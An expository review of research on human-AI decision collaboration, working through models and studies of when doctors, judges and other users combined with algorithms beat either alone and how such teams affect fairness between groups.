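Donahue and colleagues suggest that practitioners could use Lemma 10 while developing an algorithm, to guarantee that the combined system never makes unfairness worse. One problem is that the lemma's condition depends on which regimes have the highest and lowest combined loss, and a developer may not know that until people have used the algorithm.

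The other is that the lemma compares the combined disparity with the *larger* of the two original ones, which may be very large. In the earlier example where both sources do worse in the same regime, the disparity is 0.06 for the algorithm, 1.46 for the doctor alone, and 0.635 for the doctor using the algorithm. The condition holds, and the combined disparity is less than half that of the doctor alone. But it is more than ten times the algorithm's, so a hospital that bought the algorithm for its even performance would not get even performance from doctors using it.

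### An equally accurate algorithm can still widen the gap

The AI system that Groh and colleagues tested was about equally accurate across skin tones, with 47% of its suggestions correct. On the eight main diseases in the study, it raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. Even with its help, neither group was more accurate than the AI alone, so this was not complementarity. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points among primary-care physicians, but did not widen by a statistically significant amount among dermatologists.

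Primary-care physicians gained nine points on average, and their gains on light and dark skin differed by five points, so they improved on both. Both groups of patients benefited, but the disparity between them grew.

In the model, if an algorithm has the same loss for two groups and the doctor gives her own judgment the same weight w for both, the gap in the combined loss is w times the gap in the doctor's own loss, so it can only shrink. For it to widen, the doctors must in effect have given their own judgment more weight on dark skin, where they were already less accurate. A possible reason, according to Groh and colleagues, is that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin when the AI suggests an alternative.

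A more recent experiment found almost no change in the gap. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man and the other half saw a Black woman, with both actors reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions and could revise each answer after getting help from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the gap narrowed from 16 points to 15.

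This is weak evidence that AI help does not change disparities. The study used only one case, and with 25 physicians per patient it could easily have missed a change of several points. The initial gap is also puzzling, because an earlier study with the same videos found bias and this one found higher accuracy for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching.

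### Judges who follow advice for some defendants and not others

People can also use the same advice differently for different groups. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this selective compliance. They measure fairness by decisions rather than losses, asking whether people who deserve a favorable decision are equally likely to get one in each group.

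Suppose a judge working alone gives reduced sentences to 50% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and to 70% of the white ones. An algorithm recommends reduced sentences for 80% of such defendants in both groups, so it is fair by this measure. If the judge follows it only for white defendants, the rates become 50% and 80%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 30. An algorithm that recommended reduced sentences for 60% in both groups would be safer, because the gap could not exceed the original 20 points whichever group the judge followed it for.

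Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this. An algorithm never makes the gap worse, whatever the pattern of compliance, exactly when it meets three conditions:

- its own gap is no larger than the human's;
- for every type of case, it is at least as favorable to the disadvantaged group as the human is;
- for every type of case, it is no more favorable to the advantaged group than the human is.

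The result also covers people who take a weighted average of their own judgment and the algorithm's. It is a stronger guarantee than Lemma 10 because it keeps the final gap no larger than the human's own, and a developer can check it before deployment. But it requires a good estimate of how the human decides unaided. It can also be restrictive. If the human is already perfectly fair, only an algorithm that reproduces her decisions qualifies. In some settings, no algorithm can meet the conditions while also being fair on its own and at least as accurate as the human.

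Ge and colleagues applied this to 22,433 sentencing decisions in Virginia, where judges began to see an algorithmic risk score in July 2002. The score was intended to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison. Ge and colleagues used decisions from before the change to estimate how each judge would have decided alone, and decisions from 2003 and 2004 to estimate when each judge followed the tool. For nearly all of the 170 judges they evaluated, sentencing with the tool was less accurate and less fair than they estimated it would have been without it.

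Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi then simulated other algorithms. With the most accurate one, 54% of judges became less fair. With one that was fair on its own, 14% became less fair and 27% became less accurate. With an algorithm designed to meet the three conditions, only two of the 170 judges became less fair, and by a negligible amount. These simulations assume that judges would have followed a different algorithm in the same way they followed the real one, which nobody can check. The guarantee does not depend on that assumption.

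The judges whose fairness worsened most were more likely to follow a lenient recommendation when the defendant was white. Ge and colleagues summarize an earlier study of the same reform by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Hiding race from an algorithm would not necessarily help, because the judge still sees the defendant and may adjust for race herself, which can leave the final disparity as large as before or larger.

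Judges who treat the same advice differently depending on race violate Assumption 1, because two regimes with identical human and algorithm losses can have different combined losses. Lemmas 8 and 10 still hold, because their proofs require only that each combined loss lies between the human's and the algorithm's.

Another approach is to warn people that the algorithm may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a visual display of the AI's ethnic bias. They gave each criminal history to Black and white defendants of both sexes, so neither race nor sex was related to who reoffended. With the display, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, but only marginally less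 than with the recommendations alone. The bias figures were randomly generated, so the display cannot have helped by giving people accurate information about the AI. It may have reminded them to think about fairness.

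## Do the paper's assumptions fit real predictions and real users?

Most of the results so far rely on Assumption 2, which keeps the combined loss between the human's and the algorithm's in every regime. Donahue and colleagues justify it as describing someone whose final prediction lies between her initial prediction and the algorithm's. But a prediction that lies between two others can be closer to the truth than either. Suppose the true grade is 2. If the doctor predicts 3 and the algorithm predicts 1, each is off by one grade, but their average is correct.

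### Averaging two predictions can beat both

Suppose this happens in half of all cases, and in the other half the doctor and the algorithm both say 3 when the truth is 2. Each is always off by one grade, so there is a single regime with h = a = 1, and Assumption 2 requires c = 1. But a doctor who always takes the average is exactly right half the time, so c is 0.5. She does better than she or the algorithm would alone, even though the losses never vary and she always uses the same weight. Lemma 2 and Corollary 1 seem to rule this out. Her loss also falls in every regime, so without Assumption 2 the conflict between complementarity and fairness of benefit (Lemma 8) disappears.

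Corollary 1 is correct, but it concerns a constant weight on losses. Let v be a constant weight on the doctor's *prediction*, and let D be the average squared difference between her predictions and the algorithm's. If loss is squared error, then

C = (1 − v)A + vH − v(1 − v)D.

A constant weight on losses would give a loss of (1 − v)A + vH. The doctor's loss is lower than this by v(1 − v)D because her errors and the algorithm's partly cancel. When A ≤ H, some constant weight achieves complementarity exactly when D > H − A.

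The difference can be large. If the losses in Scenario 2 are average squared errors, and the doctor's and the algorithm's errors each average zero and are uncorrelated, then D is 1.25 and a doctor who always takes the simple average has a loss of 0.3125. The 2022 model gives a loss of 0.625 for the same weight, and the lowest loss that Assumption 2 allows under any weights is 0.425. Simple averaging would still beat the algorithm's loss of 0.5 with correlated errors, as long as the correlation was below about 0.61.

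Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, derives the best constant weight for squared error. He also proves that when the question is yes-or-no and the predictions are probabilities, an output between two predictions cannot beat the better one. For example, if a patient is ill, the higher probability of illness is the better prediction, and no number between the two improves on it. The proof requires only that the loss never rises when the true answer gets more probability, which is true of most common measures. By the same reasoning, an output between the two predictions cannot be worse than the worse one, so Assumption 2 holds for each such case.

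A sensible doctor may have good reason to choose a probability outside the range between her own estimate and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in a thousand has a disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Based on either flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and they rely on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. A doctor who stayed between the two estimates would still put it at 6.5%, because both estimates are 6.5%.

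Donahue and colleagues state that their loss can also represent regression (predicting a quantity), although Ferrario describes the 2022 model as one of binary classification. The paper's main example, grading the severity of a disease, is closer to regression, where Assumption 2 is least likely to hold.

### Gains across cases and gains within a case

Ferrario also judges the human-AI team by a stricter benchmark, the average of the lower of the human's and the AI's losses on each case. The usual benchmark is the lower of their two average losses. In one of his examples, the human and the AI each have an average loss of 2 and the team has 1, so the team has complementarity in the usual sense. It fails the stricter test because on every case either the human or the AI had a loss of zero, which makes the benchmark zero.

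Someone who always chooses one of the two answers can at best match this benchmark. Applied to regimes, the benchmark is the lowest average loss that Assumption 2 permits, which is 0.275 in Scenario 3. Ferrario recommends it for high-stakes work such as diagnosis, where errors on single cases matter. But a hospital cannot reliably choose the better answer on each case, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. The comparison of averages is more useful for deciding whether to use the doctor, the algorithm or both.

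In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways for a team to gain. In across-instance complementarity, the human decides some cases and the machine decides others. They measure this by the variance, across cases, of the weights given to the human's and machine's predictions. In within-instance complementarity, both contribute to the same prediction. They measure this by how close the two weights are to equal on each case.

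One of their examples of complementarity gives the human a weight of 0.3 on every case. The within-instance measure is 0.84. They print 0.84 for the across-instance measure too, but by their formula it is 0 because the weight never varies. The example is possible because they apply the weight to predictions; if they applied a constant weight to losses, Corollary 1 would rule it out.

The 2022 model captures gains across regimes but not gains from blending predictions within a regime. Rastogi and colleagues write that their framework includes the 2022 model. Their framework can reproduce that model's losses if a doctor switches between her own prediction and the algorithm's within a regime. If she blends the two predictions instead, her squared error will be lower than the 2022 formula gives whenever the predictions differ.

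Rastogi and colleagues also simulated when each kind of gain matters. The quantity to predict depended on ten features, and the simulated human and machine each saw some features that the other did not. As the number of shared features rose, the best combination relied less on blending the two predictions and more on picking one. The simulation used the best possible weights, so a real person might gain less. The result suggests that blending matters most when the two sides know different things, as in Donahue and colleagues' example of a doctor who has talked to the patient.

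### How large should a regime be?

The model allows any number of regimes, but their size affects how plausible the assumptions are.

When regimes are broad, Assumption 2 is doubtful even for someone who always picks one of the two answers and never blends them. Suppose that in 100 cases the doctor is wrong on four and the algorithm on six, including two that both get wrong. They disagree on six cases. If the doctor picks the right answer in five of those, she makes three mistakes, fewer than either alone, which violates the assumption. Splitting the 100 cases according to who is right removes the violation.

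But when regimes are that fine, Assumption 1 is hard to satisfy. It then implies that, among cases where the doctor is wrong and the algorithm is right, she follows the algorithm equally often whether she is confident or unsure and whether the scan is sharp or blurred. Her reliance can depend on whether she or the algorithm is right, which she doesn't know, but not on anything she can observe.

Assuming that the weights depend only on the human's and algorithm's losses does not affect averages, because varying weights can be replaced by their average for each pair of losses. The assumption does matter for forecasting. If a hospital changes how the algorithm displays its confidence, doctors may rely on it differently even though their losses and the algorithm's stay the same.

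Donahue and colleagues leave relaxing both assumptions to future work, and expect that dropping Assumption 1 would make the analysis much more complicated. But the analysis is easy without it when answers are simply right or wrong.

### The reliance condition in seven clinical studies

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) let the final answer depend on anything about the situation, including the doctor's state of mind. They apply their conditions to seven studies in which doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was simulated in five of the studies.

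Their central condition is Human Correction. It holds if doctors keep a right answer against a wrong AI more often than they keep a wrong answer against a right AI. This is the 2022 condition in another form. Sort the answers into four regimes, according to whether the doctor's first answer and the AI's answer were right. The difference a − h is 1 where only the doctor was right, −1 where only the AI was right, and 0 elsewhere. The weight w is the share of answers in which the doctor kept her own. So the average of w(a − h), which equals A − C, is

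The difference is the share of answers where she kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, minus the share where she kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

This is positive exactly when Human Correction holds. So if the AI is more accurate than the doctors, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for complementarity, as long as doctors never change an answer they share with the AI. Assumption 2 amounts to this last condition here. Campagner and colleagues also prove a version without it, which adds the cases where both were wrong but the final answer was right, and subtracts the cases where both were right but the final answer was wrong.

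In the study of knee MRI scans, 12 radiologists gave 1,548 answers. The AI was right 1,242 times and the radiologists using it were right 1,196 times, 46 fewer. The radiologists kept their own right answer over the AI's wrong one 202 times and their own wrong answer over the AI's right one 238 times, which accounts for 36 of the 46. When their first answer matched the AI's, they abandoned a right answer 11 times and a wrong one once, which accounts for the other 10.

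These counts also give the weights. The radiologists kept their own answer in 91% of the cases where only they were right and in 84% of the cases where only the AI was right. The weight they gave their own answer hardly varied with who was right, so it was close to the constant weight that Corollary 1 rules out.

The same calculation works for all seven studies. In this table, a gain is the number of right answers above the better of the doctors alone and the AI alone:

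| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Gain where they disagreed | Gain where they agreed | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | −36 | −10 | **−46** |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | −31 | +1 | **−30** |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | +33 | −6 | **+27** |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | −239 | −49 | **−288** |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | −14 | −7 | **−21** |
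| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | +33 | +37 | **+70** |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | +287 | +72 | **+359** |

Three of the seven studies show complementarity. Some of the margins are small. For example, the deficit of 21 in the inflammation study comes from 4,480 answers and could easily be due to chance.

Assumption 2 is not exactly true in any of the seven studies. Doctors departed from an answer they shared with the algorithm in at most 1.5% of answers in five studies, 4% in the colorectal study and 9% in the X-ray study. In that last study, 10 of the 14 answers that both doctor and algorithm had got wrong ended up right, perhaps because the doctors looked at the image again. Sticking to the shared answer every time would have changed the size of the gain or loss but not its direction in any study.

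In the four failures, doctors seem to have mostly relied on the AI too little. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right between 59% and 84% of the time, but gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one at most 16% of the time. The kidney specialists who used GPT-5 also relied on it too little. Campagner and colleagues instead attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

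They also say the 2022 paper assumes fixed weights for the human and the algorithm, but its weights can vary with the two losses, though not with anything else.

### Where do the weights come from?

Donahue and colleagues take the weights as given, while Amin and colleagues derive them from what the doctor knows and what she misunderstands. In their model, the doctor and the AI each summarize part of a common pool of evidence, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the doctor already has. She knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent, so she counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake psychologists and economists call correlation neglect.

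The quality of each source is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its error. Let t₀, t_H and t_A be the precisions of the doctor's background knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's evidence, and let T be their sum. Her average squared error when she uses the AI is

1/T + 2λt_A/T².

The doctor alone has a loss of 1/(t₀ + t_H), and the AI alone has 1/(t₀ + t_A). If t₀ and t_H are both 1 and the overlap is 60%, the losses are:

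| Precision of the AI (t_A) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.500** | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.467** |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | **0.400** | 0.433 |

A weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse, because it adds too little to make up for the double counting. When the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.21, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone (complementarity). Above that, the AI does best alone. Even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half. Complementarity never occurs if the overlap is above 75% (for these values of t₀ and t_H).

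The doctor in this model gives the AI's evidence the same weight for every patient. With the AI's help she can still do better than either of them alone, because she blends evidence within each case, and this breaks the lower limit in Assumption 2. She can also do worse than both, which breaks the upper limit. With an overlap of 90% and an AI as precise as she is, each has a loss of 0.5 alone, and she has a loss of 0.533 with the AI's help.

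Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable AI will eventually do better alone. This conclusion assumes that doctors never learn to allow for the overlap. A doctor who combined the evidence correctly would always gain from it, and the AI alone would never be the best choice.

In a later paper, *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023), the algorithm has a different task. It ranks n options and shows its top k, and the person picks one of those. Success means picking the best option, so the model has no regimes and no combined loss to constrain. Donahue and her coauthors prove that if the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and rank the options independently, a shortlist of two gives a strictly higher chance of success than either has alone.

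Suppose, for example, that there are three possible diagnoses, and a ranking becomes half as likely with each pair of diagnoses it puts in the wrong order. The doctor and the algorithm would each put the right diagnosis first 57.1% of the time. If the algorithm shows its top two and the doctor chooses between them, she picks the right one 59.9% of the time. The combination does better because the algorithm sometimes removes a wrong diagnosis that she would have chosen, and she sometimes chooses the right one when the algorithm had ranked it second.

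The benefit depends on the doctor's ranking being independent of the algorithm's. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi find that the pair does worse if the doctor is anchored, meaning that the algorithm's order influences her own ranking. In the example, a doctor who started from the algorithm's order and added only her own errors would be right just 47.6% of the time.

Song, Shahkar and colleagues, including Donahue, extend the shortlist model to people and algorithms that value the options differently (*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, 2025). They prove that a person gains if the algorithm reverses the order of the two options she values least, and loses if it moves her favorite down. For instance, a driver who sometimes confuses the best route with the second best chooses better from a list of only the best and the worst.

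The same thing happens with the three diagnoses. If the algorithm's errors center on an order that swaps the two wrong diagnoses, it still puts the right one first 57.1% of the time, but the doctor's success rises from 59.9% to 62.6%. Her success rises because the algorithm now more often pairs the right diagnosis with the wrong one she is less likely to confuse with it.

Song and colleagues also ask when every type of user does better with the algorithm than alone, which they call uplift. Uplift resembles fairness of benefit, but it doesn't require the team to beat the algorithm, because the algorithm's accuracy has no single meaning when users want different things. An algorithm without random errors can maximize the users' total benefit, but in some populations a noisier algorithm can achieve uplift when a more accurate one can't. The noise occasionally puts a minority's favorite on the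 list, and most other users ignore it.
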